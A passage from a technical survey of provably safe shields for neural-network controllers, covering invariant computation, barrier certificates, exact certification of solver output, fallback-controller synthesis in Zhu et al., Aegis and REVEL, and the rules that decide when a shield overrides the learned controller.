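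The computation does not always end. *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2023) gives conditions under which finitely many inequalities are enough. The controlled system must settle on its own, and the constrained quantities, observed over time, must determine the whole state. If a system instead keeps rotating its state by a fixed angle and never returns exactly to an earlier position, the states that always stay inside a square form a disk, which finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe. The paper adds that the linear programs require a lot of computation when there are many state variables or the system settles slowly.

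Controllers that track an externally chosen target, such as a speed, can also need infinitely many inequalities. *Finite-Time Computation of Polyhedral Input-Saturated Output-Admissible Sets* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to shrink the range of permitted targets slightly and accept a somewhat smaller invariant set.

Shi and colleagues stop the computation only when the next state stays strictly inside every limit. With θ = −0.2, the small system never moves, so a state at the limit stays there and their test never succeeds, even though |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant. Aegis produces no shield when the computation fails, but they report that this did not happen in any of their eight test systems.

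### Raising the degree of the polynomial

When Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the invariant, they also tested each resulting shield in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps and counted its interventions. Overhead is the extra running time compared with the unshielded network.

| System | Degree | Interventions | Share of all steps | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 40,542 | 0.81% | 7.8% |
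| | 8 | 30,787 | 0.62% | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 128,851 | 2.58% | 7.0% |
| | 8 | 123,671 | 2.47% | 26.9% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 2 | 43,952 | 0.88% | 8.4% |
| | 4 | 37,990 | 0.76% | 9.2% |

The missing rows are for searches that found no invariant. For the platoon, raising the degree from two to four cut interventions by 14 percent but tripled the solving time.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's main experiment, which also used degree four but recorded 65 interventions for the pendulum, 236 for the car and 1,080 for the platoon. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the figures in the table are best compared only with one another. The overhead also does not depend only on the number of terms. The platoon's polynomial can have nearly ten times as many terms as the car's polynomial of degree eight, yet its overhead is a third as large. One likely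 reason is that the platoon's network is bigger, so the same extra work is a smaller share of the total.

The search for an invariant can run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) works from measurements instead of a known model, which adds many quantities to the polynomial conditions. There are already 11 for a system with two state variables and one command. The first version of the method could not handle more than two state variables on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) suggests replacing one complicated polynomial with several simpler ones, which keeps the degree low.

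### Rounding errors and exact checks

Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers and stop when the remaining error is small, so the coefficients they return may satisfy the conditions only approximately, and a proof that relies on them can be wrong. The simplex method can solve linear programs exactly, but Roux points out that semidefinite programs have no equivalent.

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, shows this with a loop of two instructions. The loop replaces x1 with x1·x2 and then sets x2 to −x1, beginning anywhere within 1.5 of the origin. A solver returned the following polynomial, which should stay positive throughout every run:

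1 + 2.46x1² + 2.46x2² − 2.46x1²x2² − 0.0000005x1⁴ − 0.0000005x2⁴

The two tiny coefficients are a sign of numerical error, but removing them does not help. From x1 = x2 = 1.06, the polynomial is already negative after three passes through the loop. Roux warns that such methods "can yield incorrect results without warning". His 2025 talk includes another case, a degree-six polynomial that other researchers had wrongly published as an invariant.

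Small coefficients can matter in shields too. Zhu and colleagues print the first invariant for their oscillator with coefficients rounded to one decimal place. The oscillator is unsafe when its position or velocity exceeds 5 in either direction, so the polynomial should be positive at position 0 and velocity −40, but as printed it is about −17,000. The original may well have been correct, because a fourth-power velocity term with a coefficient of only 0.02 would make the polynomial positive there, and rounding would have erased it. The error is unlikely to cause a crash, because the oscillator would have to jump to that velocity in a single step, but the printed formula does not prove the controller safe.

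An SMT solver can check a finished certificate with exact arithmetic, but this may be slow. The 2025 paper on k-inductive certificates cites work in which finding certificates took about two minutes, while checking them with Z3 could hit a six-hour time limit. Faster checks use the matrix Q that the sum-of-squares solver has found.

Roux checks Q without exact arithmetic. Suppose Q has s rows and reproduces the polynomial with an error of at most δ in each entry. If subtracting sδ from each diagonal entry leaves Q positive semidefinite, then some positive semidefinite matrix close to Q reproduces the polynomial exactly. Ordinary computer arithmetic is enough for this test, provided the software accounts for rounding errors.

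The test needs a margin, which the solver's matrix may not have. In the earlier example, q = −3 gives a matrix that only just passes, and changing its bottom right entry from 5 to 4.999 makes it fail. With q = −2, every entry could be wrong by 0.2 and the proof would still hold. Roux therefore has the solver look for a matrix with enough margin from the start, which he calls padding. He and Érik Martin-Dorel also built ValidSDP, which runs the check inside the proof assistant Rocq so that users don't have to trust the numerical solver. ValidSDP proved a polynomial with about 80 terms nonnegative in 0.46 seconds.

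Other methods convert the approximate answer into exact fractions. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) rounds the entries of Q to fractions, adjusts them until they reproduce the polynomial exactly, and then tests whether the adjusted matrix is still positive semidefinite. *Almost tight spherical 2e-designs* (2026), a paper in pure mathematics, uses a similar method and reserves a margin beforehand, between a billionth and 0.03. It used a higher-precision solver when ordinary precision was not accurate enough. The final check is exact and does not depend on how the solver found its answer. Rounding to fractions cannot always work, because some semidefinite programs have only irrational solutions.

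*Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, November 2026) presents a method that works even when the solver's matrix has no margin. The method rounds the solver's answer to fractions, converts the error left in each condition into a constant, and then shifts the unknown polynomial to offset those constants. For the small system, suppose a solver returned c2 = 1 and c0 = −1.0000001. These values narrowly fail the unsafe condition, but raising c0 by 0.0000002 fixes that and leaves plenty of room in the start condition.

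The step condition is harder to repair this way because the constant c0 cancels out of E(s′) − E(s), so shifting it has no effect. At any state where the controller holds the system still, the difference is exactly zero for every E, which leaves no margin for error. One fix is to require E(s′) ≤ 0.5E(s) instead, which still prevents E from becoming positive once it is at or below zero. In the small system with c2 = 1, E(0.5x) − 0.5E(x) equals −0.25x² + 0.5c0. Since c0 is at most −0.25, this is never above −0.125, so small rounding errors can no longer invalidate the proof.

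## Searching for the fallback controller's parameters

The proof methods in the previous section need a finished controller, so software first has to choose values for unknowns such as θ in u = θx. It usually does this with a counterexample loop.

### What a failure rules out

In the small system, a run that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.5(1.2 + θ)^t after t steps, which exceeds 1 when (1.2 + θ)^t exceeds 2. With θ = 0, the run fails at the fourth step. Any θ above 2^(1/4) − 1.2, or about −0.011, also fails by that step, so the loop can rule out all of these values. The loop ends once it tries a value that passes the proof, such as −0.7.

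The loop might never end if the rule for choosing the next candidate is bad. Suppose the software always makes the smallest change that avoids the last failure. It then tries −0.011, which survives the fourth step but fails at the fifth. That failure rules out values above −0.051, and the next candidate fails at the sixth step. Even a failure at step 100 rules out only values above −0.193. The candidates keep getting closer to −0.2, the largest safe value, but never reach it.

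For a pendulum or a car, usually no simple formula turns a failed run into a range of parameters to exclude, so synthesis tools use failures mainly to decide where to search next.

### Imitating the network

Zhu and colleagues look for a controller that behaves like the network. Their search runs a candidate program in simulation and scores every state it visits. At a safe state, the score is minus the squared difference between the program's command and the network's command. At an unsafe state, it is a large fixed penalty. The search starts with every unknown at zero and repeats one step:

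```
repeat until θ settles:
    δ = random direction
    score1 = total score of runs with θ + ν*δ
    score2 = total score of runs with θ - ν*δ
    θ = θ + α * (score1 - score2)/ν * δ
```

Here ν is a small number that sets how far apart the two trial controllers are, and α is the learning rate. The step moves θ toward whichever trial scored better.

In the small system, the network from the first section learned u = −0.1x and fails at the eighth step. Suppose the search for a program that imitates it has reached θ = −0.5, with ν = 0.1, δ = 1 and α = 0.1, and tests each trial on one long run from 0.5. The trial at −0.4 scores −0.0625 and the trial at −0.6 scores −0.0977, so θ moves up to about −0.465. If ν is small, further steps bring θ to about −0.29, where the state shrinks by 9 percent per step. This controller is safe even though the network it imitates is not, partly because the search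 compares commands along the program's own runs. A program that shrinks the state quickly also shrinks all the later differences from the network.

The result depends on the length of the runs. Starting from 0.5, the network's own rule reaches no unsafe state within seven steps, so θ = −0.1 gets a perfect score and the search cannot improve on it. The penalty applies only to failures that happen during the simulated runs, so a proof is still needed afterward.

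### From a failed proof to a new branch

When a proof attempt fails, the solver usually cannot point to a run that goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore define a counterexample as a starting state that no proof covers yet. The controller might be perfectly safe from that state. Their loop works like this:

```
while some starting state s0 is not covered:
    r = diameter of the set of starting states
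    repeat:
        region = starting states within r of s0
        P = program that imitates the network from region
        try to find an invariant for P that contains region
        if found:
            add P and its invariant as a new branch
            leave the inner loop
        r = r/2
```

The first attempt always covers the whole set of starting states because r begins at the set's diameter. After each failed proof, the software halves r and searches again, since a safe program may be easier to find for fewer starting states. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether any starting state remains uncovered.

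This loop produced the two-branch program for the oscillator in the section on templates. The oscillator's position x changes at the rate y, and its velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + u. The software picked the first starting state, (−0.46, −0.36), at random, then added the second branch to cover the state (2.249, 2). The program needs both branches because, according to the printed polynomials, the corner (−2.5, 2) of the starting region lies only in the first controller's invariant, while (2.249, 2) lies only in the second's.

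Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that the combined program is safe from every starting state if the loop ends. The program uses the first branch whose invariant contains the current state. That branch's controller keeps the state inside the same invariant, so the next step uses either the same branch or an earlier one. A program with three branches can therefore switch at most twice in a run. It never reaches an unsafe state because none of the invariants contains one.

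The theorem does not guarantee that the loop will end. The radius r can shrink forever, and there is no limit on the number of uncovered states the software may have to handle. Both loops ended for all 15 test systems, but it is easy to construct a case where the inner loop never ends. If the search for the small system uses seven-step runs and the network u = −0.1x, the search returns θ = −0.1 every time. Halving the region does not help, because the state eventually grows past 1 from every start other than zero.

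### Three controllers for one pendulum

The search for the 23-degree pendulum's three branches took 1,107 seconds. The table shows the three controllers, with the angle η and angular velocity ω in radians. The last column, calculated from the printed polynomials, gives the angles each invariant contains when the pendulum is at rest. Positive angles are to the right.

| Branch | Command | Angles covered at rest |
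|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.28η − 10.09ω | −22.7° to 14.6° |
| 2 | −17.34η − 10.74ω | −21.1° to 17.4° |
| 3 | −25.79η − 16.25ω | −8.6° to 22.1° |

The program uses the first controller for most motionless positions. It uses the second at 16 degrees to the right and the third, which pushes about 50% harder for the same angle, at 20 degrees. The first two controllers are almost identical, and the second mainly adds a few degrees of coverage on the right. The division between left and right probably reflects where the searches happened to start, since the pendulum is symmetric.

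### Why not train the linear controller directly?

Zhu and colleagues tried training a linear controller, which has only two unknowns, directly on the pendulum, without a network. It had to keep the pendulum from falling while using only commands between −1 and 1, as a device with little power might require. This limit is tight, since the controller they found without it, −12.05η − 5.87ω, commands −6.3 when the pendulum leans 20 degrees and is moving outward at 20 degrees per second.

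They tried random search and policy gradient methods, which adjust each parameter according to its estimated effect on the reward. Neither produced a safe controller, despite many changes to the learning rates and rewards, and they attribute this failure to overfitting. When they first trained a network and then searched for a linear controller that imitated it, they quickly found one that stayed within the limit.

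Imitation probably helps because the network supplies a target command at every state, whereas a reward only roughly indicates which command would have been better. This single example, reported without success rates, shows that a suitable linear controller can exist even when ordinary training cannot find it, but it does not establish that direct training usually fails.

### Starting from a classical controller

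Aegis begins with a controller from classical control theory and repairs it. Shi and colleagues first approximate the system with a linear model. For a pendulum near upright, this approximation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. To build the model, the software changes each state variable and each command slightly in both directions and measures how the system's rates of change respond. It needs only a simulator's inputs and outputs, not the underlying equations.

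The software then calculates a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimizes a weighted total of squared states and squared commands over an endless run. In the small system with equal weights, the total is

x(0)² + u(0)² + x(1)² + u(1)² + ...

and the best controller is u = −0.794x. If commands cost 100 times as much, the answer is −0.384x, a gentler push that takes longer to bring the state to zero. Both controllers are safe. The user has to supply the weights.

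With more state variables, an LQR controller may be unsafe because its cost function does not include the safety limits. It can eventually bring every state to zero and still break a limit on the way. Controller A from the previous section is not an LQR controller, but it has the same problem. It settles from any start, but from x = y = 0.7 its next x is 1.19, which is over the limit. Zhu and colleagues report that LQR controllers regularly violated the safety limits in their experiments.

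Aegis then computes the controller's maximal output admissible set, the invariant described in the previous section. Any starting state outside this set is a counterexample. For example, if controller A's starting states extended to 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corner (0.7, 0.7) would be a counterexample. The controller would actually fail from that corner, at least in the linear model, whereas it may not fail from an uncovered state in Zhu and colleagues' loop.

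The software then simulates a run from each counterexample. At every step it slightly raises and lowers the controller's coefficients, compares the rewards for the resulting commands, and moves the coefficients in the direction that gives the higher reward. Suppose the small system's reward is minus the square of the next state, and the current controller is u = θx with θ = −0.1, at x = 0.5. Changing θ to −0.11 gives a reward of −0.297, while −0.09 gives −0.308. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves θ from −0.1 to −0.155.

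After these updates, Aegis recomputes the admissible set and repeats the process until the set contains all starting states. When the loop stops, the controller is safe in the linear model. Shi and colleagues call the algorithm "conditionally complete", meaning it finds a safe controller if the admissible set is computable and the updates converge. They do not prove convergence, and Aegis cannot add branches if the updates fail to converge.

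When Shi and colleagues skipped the repair step and used the original LQR controller, an average of 43 in 1,000 shielded runs became unsafe across their eight test systems, compared with none when they repaired the controller.

### Whether the network is a good model to copy

Shi and colleagues chose rewards over imitation because the network may be unsafe, and copying it could reproduce its mistakes in the fallback controller, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose imitation because a shield built from a controller similar to the network should interrupt the network less often.

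The search can copy mistakes, as the seven-step runs in the small system show. This affects whether the search succeeds more than whether the finished shield is safe, because an unsafe controller will fail the proof however the search found it. Rewards can also mislead the search. A reward that mostly favors speed or low energy use may provide little information about how to avoid a crash.

Safety and resemblance to the network can conflict. In one of Zhu and colleagues' test systems, which had 18 state variables, the network made so many unsafe decisions that the penalty dominated the search. The resulting controller resembled the network less closely, and 26 percent of the shield's interventions there were unnecessary.

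Resemblance should matter even more for Aegis, whose override rule compares the fallback controller's command with the network's. If the two usually disagree, the shield must either intervene often or tolerate large differences. Aegis still needed fewer interventions on average than Zhu and colleagues' method, but the two tools also use different override rules, so the comparison does not show whether imitation helps. An experiment that changed only the search's scoring rule would be a better test.

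Imitation also requires running the network many times. Shi and colleagues found that Zhu and colleagues' method took much longer with larger networks, while Aegis's synthesis time stayed fairly stable. They suggest that constraint solving is responsible, but the solver works on the synthesized program, not on the network. Running the network is a likelier cause, since Zhu and colleagues say it took up most of the synthesis time in their simplest systems.

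### Repeating the search during training

Both tools build a shield for a network that has already finished training. REVEL, by Anderson and colleagues, starts from its handwritten shield and repeats three steps while the network is still learning:

1. **Lift.** The software trains a network to copy the shield's fallback controller. The network and shield then run together, and the combination is safe because its safety depends only on the shield.
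2. **Update.** Reinforcement learning improves the network while the shield blocks unsafe commands.
3. **Project.** The software synthesizes a new shield that imitates the improved combination as closely as it can while remaining provably safe.

The projection step avoids failed proofs by checking a range of parameters before the search moves through it. In the small system, suppose the current fallback controller is u = −0.7x and the network outputs −0.1x. The software might first check every θ between −0.9 and −0.5. These controllers multiply the state by between 0.3 and 0.7, so all of them are safe. The search can then move toward the network as far as −0.5, where the software checks a new range around that value. When a range extends above −0.2, the software trims off the unsafe part. The search ends at −0.2, the safe controller closest to the network.

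For larger systems, REVEL does these checks with abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The bounds may also include states it cannot reach, so REVEL sometimes discards safe controllers. It discards fewer of them when it checks a small range of parameters at a time, and the search can still move far from its starting point over many steps.

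Anderson and colleagues also analyze how good the resulting shields become. Under simplifying assumptions, the average cost of the shields over T rounds exceeds the cost of the best possible shield by at most the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

Here σ measures the noise in the estimated gradients, ε the error in the projection step and β the bias from sampling. L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes. More rounds reduce only the 1/T part. The last term appears because the network learns nothing useful from a step at which the shield chose the command. One assumption is that the cost is convex over the space of controllers, so the formula is better read as an explanation of what slows learning than as a prediction for a real robot.

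### Ten tests of shields that change during training

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with three alternatives. The first was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to which they added a penalty for safety violations. The second was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behavior below a limit. The third was REVEL with its original handwritten shield left unchanged.

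Four of the ten test systems are cars that must reach a destination without breaking a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. Two are robots near an obstacle. The others are an underpowered car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill, a pendulum with a speed limit, a car that follows another car, and a car that must loop around an obstacle. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL spent on its network and its shields.

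| System | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL network time | REVEL shield time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle off the direct path | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
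| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Following a car | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules in eight of the ten systems. Although CPO is designed for safe learning, it had 9,906 violations on the pendulum, almost a tenth of its 100,000 training steps. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations during training, provided the worst-case model covers everything the real system can do.

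Staying safe usually didn't hurt performance much. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven systems. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It did better than the fixed shield on four systems, with large gains on the noisy road and the hill-climbing task, but showed no clear improvement on the other six. The fixed shield was also safe, so these performance gains are the main reason to keep synthesizing new shields.

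In the car-following test, the car should stay as close as possible to the car ahead without hitting it. In the trajectories Anderson and colleagues plot, the cars trained with DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. The car with the fixed shield braked first and kept a larger gap than necessary. REVEL's car, which had a better shield, closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a collision.

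The main drawback is computing time. REVEL synthesized five new shields in each training run. For the noisy road in two dimensions, each shield took about 85 minutes on average, and synthesis took 96.5 percent of the total time. For the pendulum, which has a simpler safety rule, each new shield took about 23 seconds. Across the eight slower systems, synthesis took 87 percent of the time on average.

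The guarantee in these experiments also covers only a fixed number of steps from any state in the trusted set, so it is weaker than an invariant that holds forever.

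## The rule that decides when to override the learned controller

A fallback controller that has been proved safe protects the system only if the shield switches to it in time. Zhu et al. and Anderson et al. decide when to switch by predicting where the network's command would take the system. Shi et al. instead measure how far the network's command is from the fallback controller's. The safety proof extends to the whole shielded system under the prediction rule, but not automatically under the comparison rule.

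### Predicting the next state

The shield built by Zhu and colleagues applies the network's command only if the predicted next state lies in the invariant. In the small system, the invariant is |x| ≤ 1, so the shield applies the network's command u when |1.2x + u| ≤ 1 and the fallback controller's command, −0.7x, otherwise.

If the network always outputs 0, a state that starts at 0.5 grows to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864 without intervention. The next state would be 1.037, so the shield sends −0.605, which brings the state down to 0.432. The state then grows again until the shield intervenes again five steps later.

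The shield has to look ahead because each command lasts for a whole time step, and the system can jump over the boundary of the invariant in that step. For example, a command of 1.5 takes the small system from 0 to 1.5 in one step. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treats time as continuous, so its safe controller only needs to act at the boundary, and any command is allowed inside.

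In REVEL, Anderson and colleagues let a command through only if every next state their worst-case model permits is in the invariant. Suppose an unknown push of up to 0.1 in either direction also acts on the small system at each step. The network's command must then satisfy |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. The set |x| ≤ 1 is still an invariant, because the fallback controller takes the state no further than 0.6.

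*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a prediction rule for a network that also chooses how long to wait before its next command. The shield predicts one safety-critical quantity, such as an angle. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, an LQR controller takes over and the waiting time drops to its minimum. The threshold is below the angle at which the LQR controller's command would reach its limit. If the small system's commands could not exceed 0.49, −0.7x would reach that limit at |x| = 0.7, so the threshold would be just under 0.7. This threshold is cautious, because a command of −0.49 can still bring the state from 1 down to 0.71.

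These shields all use limits that designers work out in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes an alternative for Simplex systems, which is to calculate their possible future behavior while they run, within the available computing time.

### Why the prediction rule is safe with any network

The proof is short:

1. The run begins in the invariant, because the invariant contains all starting states.
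2. Suppose the state is in the invariant at some time step. If the network's command goes through, the next state is also in the invariant, because the shield has just checked this. If the shield replaces the command, the next state is in the invariant because the fallback controller never leaves it.
3. The state is therefore always in the invariant, which contains no unsafe state.

The proof assumes that the prediction is right but assumes nothing about the network, so it also holds for an untrained or faulty one. Anderson and colleagues can therefore keep updating their network during training without proving anything new about it.

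It does not show that the system settles down. The barrier certificate E never rises under the fallback controller, but it can rise under the network as long as it stays at or below zero. With E = x² − 1, the shield allows a command that takes the small system from x = 0 to x = 0.9, which raises E from −1 to −0.19.

The same argument works for a fallback program with several branches. The shield accepts a predicted state if it lies in any branch's invariant. The network may move the system back and forth between invariants, so the limit on how often the program switches branches no longer applies, but every state the system reaches has a branch that can keep it safe. Zhu and colleagues' printed programs end with an "abort" instruction for states outside all the invariants. The system never reaches those states if the model is correct.

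### Comparing the two commands

The Aegis shield by Shi and colleagues overrides the network's command u when |u − K| > λ, where K is the fallback controller's command. The shield makes no prediction. For their pendulum, synthesis produced λ ≈ 0.22.

A small λ causes frequent interventions, and a large one can let unsafe commands through. Aegis looks for the λ that minimizes

log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1).

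V is the number of safety violations in simulated runs with the shield, and I is the number of interventions. V* is the number of necessary interventions, meaning those that prevented a violation. It can differ from the number of failures without a shield, because an intervention changes the system's path and can lead to a new danger later in the run.

The logarithm makes the first few violations matter most. With natural logarithms, going from no violations to one adds 0.69 to the score, while going from 99 to 100 adds only 0.01. The second term rewards shields whose interventions are mostly necessary, and it is always between −1 and 0. Adding 1 to V and I avoids taking the logarithm of zero or dividing by zero.

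The table applies the formula to some invented results. Lower scores are better.

| Result of the simulations | V | V* | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shield never intervenes | 79 | 0 | 0 | 4.38 |
| The shield intervenes at every step | 0 | 79 | 5,000,000 | about 0 |
| No violations, most interventions necessary | 0 | 80 | 100 | −0.79 |
| No violations, few interventions necessary | 0 | 20 | 99 | −0.20 |
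| One violation, all interventions necessary | 1 | 99 | 99 | −0.30 |

In the last two rows, the threshold with one violation scores better than a threshold with none, which is a weakness in the formula. This cannot happen with two or more violations, because log 3 is 1.10 and the second term can subtract at most 1. A designer who uses this formula should therefore check separately that the chosen threshold had no violations.

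### Tuning the threshold by simulation

Each score requires many simulated runs, so testing thousands of thresholds would be slow. Shi and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to test next:

1. Run simulations with a threshold and compute its score.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested threshold and how uncertain each prediction is.
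3. Choose the threshold with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best threshold.

Expected improvement is higher for thresholds that look good and for thresholds we know little about. Suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is −0.5. One untested threshold will almost certainly score −0.55, an improvement of 0.05. Another is equally likely to score −0.7 or −0.1. Its average score is worse, but its expected improvement is half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the software tests it first.

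### The largest threshold that is safe for every network

The safety proof for Aegis's fallback controller does not cover steps where the system executes the network's command, so the evidence that the threshold λ is safe comes from the simulations. Shi and colleagues do not derive a threshold that is safe for every network, but one is easy to derive for the small system.

Let d be the difference between the command the shield finally sends and the fallback controller's command, −0.7x. If the network's command goes through, |d| is at most λ, and if the shield replaces it, d is 0. The next state is

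x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) + d = 0.5x(t) + d.

From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + λ from zero. If λ ≤ 0.5, the system therefore stays within |x| ≤ 1 whatever the network does.

No larger threshold is safe for every network. With λ = 0.6, a network that always uses the full allowance in the positive direction moves the state from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 1.025. More generally, such a network drives the state toward 2λ, which is above 1 whenever λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.501, the state first exceeds 1 at the eighth step, so a seven-step simulation would miss the failure.

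The shield with λ = 0.6 can fail even with a simple network. The network u = −0.1x differs from the fallback controller by 0.6|x|, which exceeds 0.6 only when |x| is already above 1. The shield therefore never intervenes in time, and the system becomes unsafe at the eighth step, as it would without a shield.

For this network, a threshold of 0.54 would work. The shield would intervene whenever |x| exceeded 0.9, and the network takes the state no further than 0.99 when |x| is 0.9 or less. But a network that always pushed outward by 0.54 would take the state to 0.79, 0.935 and then 1.0075. A threshold tuned for one network may therefore be unsafe for its replacement, so engineers would have to retune λ whenever they changed the network.

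The provably safe threshold is also less permissive than the prediction rule. At x = 0, the prediction rule allows any command between −1 and 1, while the threshold λ = 0.5 allows only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. At every state in the invariant, the prediction rule's range is twice as wide and includes every command the threshold rule allows.

For any system, if a threshold is provably safe because every command it allows keeps the system inside some invariant, then a prediction rule with the same invariant allows all those commands too. A proved threshold therefore cannot be inherently more permissive than a prediction rule. Shi and colleagues say that comparing commands directly makes their shields more permissive, and in their tests Aegis did intervene less often than Zhu and colleagues' method. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' invariants were unnecessarily small, or because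 the tuned thresholds were larger than a proof would allow.

### Including the difference in the proof

A designer can make the threshold rule safe for every network by treating the network's allowed deviation as a bounded disturbance, like a gust of wind, and proving that the fallback controller can withstand it. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) treats a learned controller this way, but uses a weighted average of the learned controller's command and a robust conventional controller's command instead of switching between them.

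For linear systems, *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (2022) defines the kind of set that such a proof needs. From any state in the set, the controller's next state plus any allowed disturbance must stay in the set. For the small system, |x| ≤ c is such a set when 0.5c + λ ≤ c, so c ≥ 2λ. Since c can be at most 1, λ can again be at most 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues' proof method already accepts bounded disturbances, such as the curvature of the road in a lane-keeping test, so designers might adapt it to check thresholds. They may need a different step condition, though. In the small system, E = x² − 1 fails the usual condition, because a disturbance that pushes the system away from 0 makes E rise. The condition E(s′) ≤ 0.5E(s), mentioned earlier as a protection against rounding errors, does work:

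0.5E(x) − E(0.5x + d) = (0.5x − d)² + 0.5 − 2d².

The right side is never negative when |d| ≤ 0.5, so this proves the whole range of safe thresholds.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, apply the same idea to networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead at every time step and carries out only the first command. They choose a maximum difference ε between the network's command and the original controller's, then tighten the safety limits on the planned states to leave room for the resulting errors. If a change in the state grows by at most a factor L per step, and a change in the command shifts the next state by at most M times as much, the margin after n steps is

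Mε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

This margin can grow quickly because it doesn't account for how feedback corrects earlier errors. For the small system, L is 1.2 and M is 1. With ε = 0.1, the margin after six steps is 0.99, which leaves almost none of the safe region for the plan. The total error stays below 0.2 when the calculation includes the feedback from −0.7x.

Alsmeier and colleagues also have to show that their network stays within ε. They do this by limiting how sharply its output can change and by covering the possible states densely enough with training data. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) instead calculates the largest difference between a network and its baseline controller. If the baseline is a model predictive controller designed to withstand disturbances of at least that size, the network also keeps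 the system stable. A threshold shield needs neither method, because it blocks any command that differs from the baseline's by more than λ.

The allowed difference can also depend on the state. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026), a learned controller adds corrections to a robot arm's conventional controller, and a formula caps each correction according to the current state. The cap keeps the tracking error within a proven bound whatever the learned controller outputs, provided the conventional controller meets certain stability assumptions.

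In the small system, a cap of 1 − 0.5|x| would be safe. It allows a difference of 1 at x = 0, as the prediction rule does, and 0.5 at |x| = 1. Capping also preserves more of the network's command than replacing it does. If the network outputs 0.8 at x = 0 and the limit is 0.5, Aegis sends 0, but a cap would send 0.5.

### When a shield is worse than none

Shi and colleagues removed one part of Aegis at a time to test how much each contributes. The table shows the average number of unsafe runs across their eight test systems.

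| Setup | Unsafe runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 79 |
| Complete Aegis shield | 0 |
| Original LQR controller, tuned threshold | 43 |
| Repaired controller, random threshold | 117 |

A shield with an unproved controller still prevented almost half of the failures. A shield with a proved controller and a random threshold caused more failures than it prevented and intervened about twice as often as the complete shield. In these tests, safety depended more on the threshold, which Aegis tunes by simulation, than on the proof of the controller.

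Shi and colleagues explain that a random threshold may be too strict, which wastes computation, or too lenient, which lets unsafe commands through. That does not explain why the shield did worse than no shield, because a very strict threshold leaves the proved fallback controller in charge and a very lenient one leaves the network's commands unchanged. The extra failures probably come from switching between the two controllers, because the network can take the system to a state from which the fallback controller is no longer safe.

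Controllers A and B from the section on invariants show how this can happen. Both are safe on their own when x and y start within 0.5 of zero. Suppose A is the network, B is the fallback controller, and the shield intervenes when they differ by more than 0.8 on either command. At x = y = 0.5, the largest difference is 0.6, so the shield lets A's commands through, and they take the system to (0.85, 0.25). There the difference is 1.02, so the shield switches to B, which takes the system to (0.425, 1.145). The shield has therefore pushed y over the limit, which neither controller would have done alone.

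A prediction rule based on B's invariant, 3x² + y² ≤ 1, would have prevented this. The state (0.85, 0.25) lies outside that set, so the shield would have switched to B at the first step, while B could still keep the system safe.

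## Deriving the shield's conditions by symbolic reasoning

The override rules in the previous section rely on numbers from a solver or a simulation. CESAR, by Kabra and colleagues, fills in whole conditions instead. It treats safety as a game and derives the conditions by algebra.

### A game against the environment

In the train example from the section on templates, the controller is one player and chooses at each turn whether to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. The environment is the other player and chooses how long the train moves before the controller's next turn, up to T seconds, and how many turns there are. The environment wins if the train reaches the end point e. A controller that wins against the worst possible timing is safe with any timing, including that of real surroundings, which isn't chosen to defeat it.

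The invariant should contain every state from which the controller can win however the environment plays. Differential game logic, a formal language for games of this kind, expresses that set in one line:

I = [((accelerate ∩ brake); move)*] (e − p > 0)

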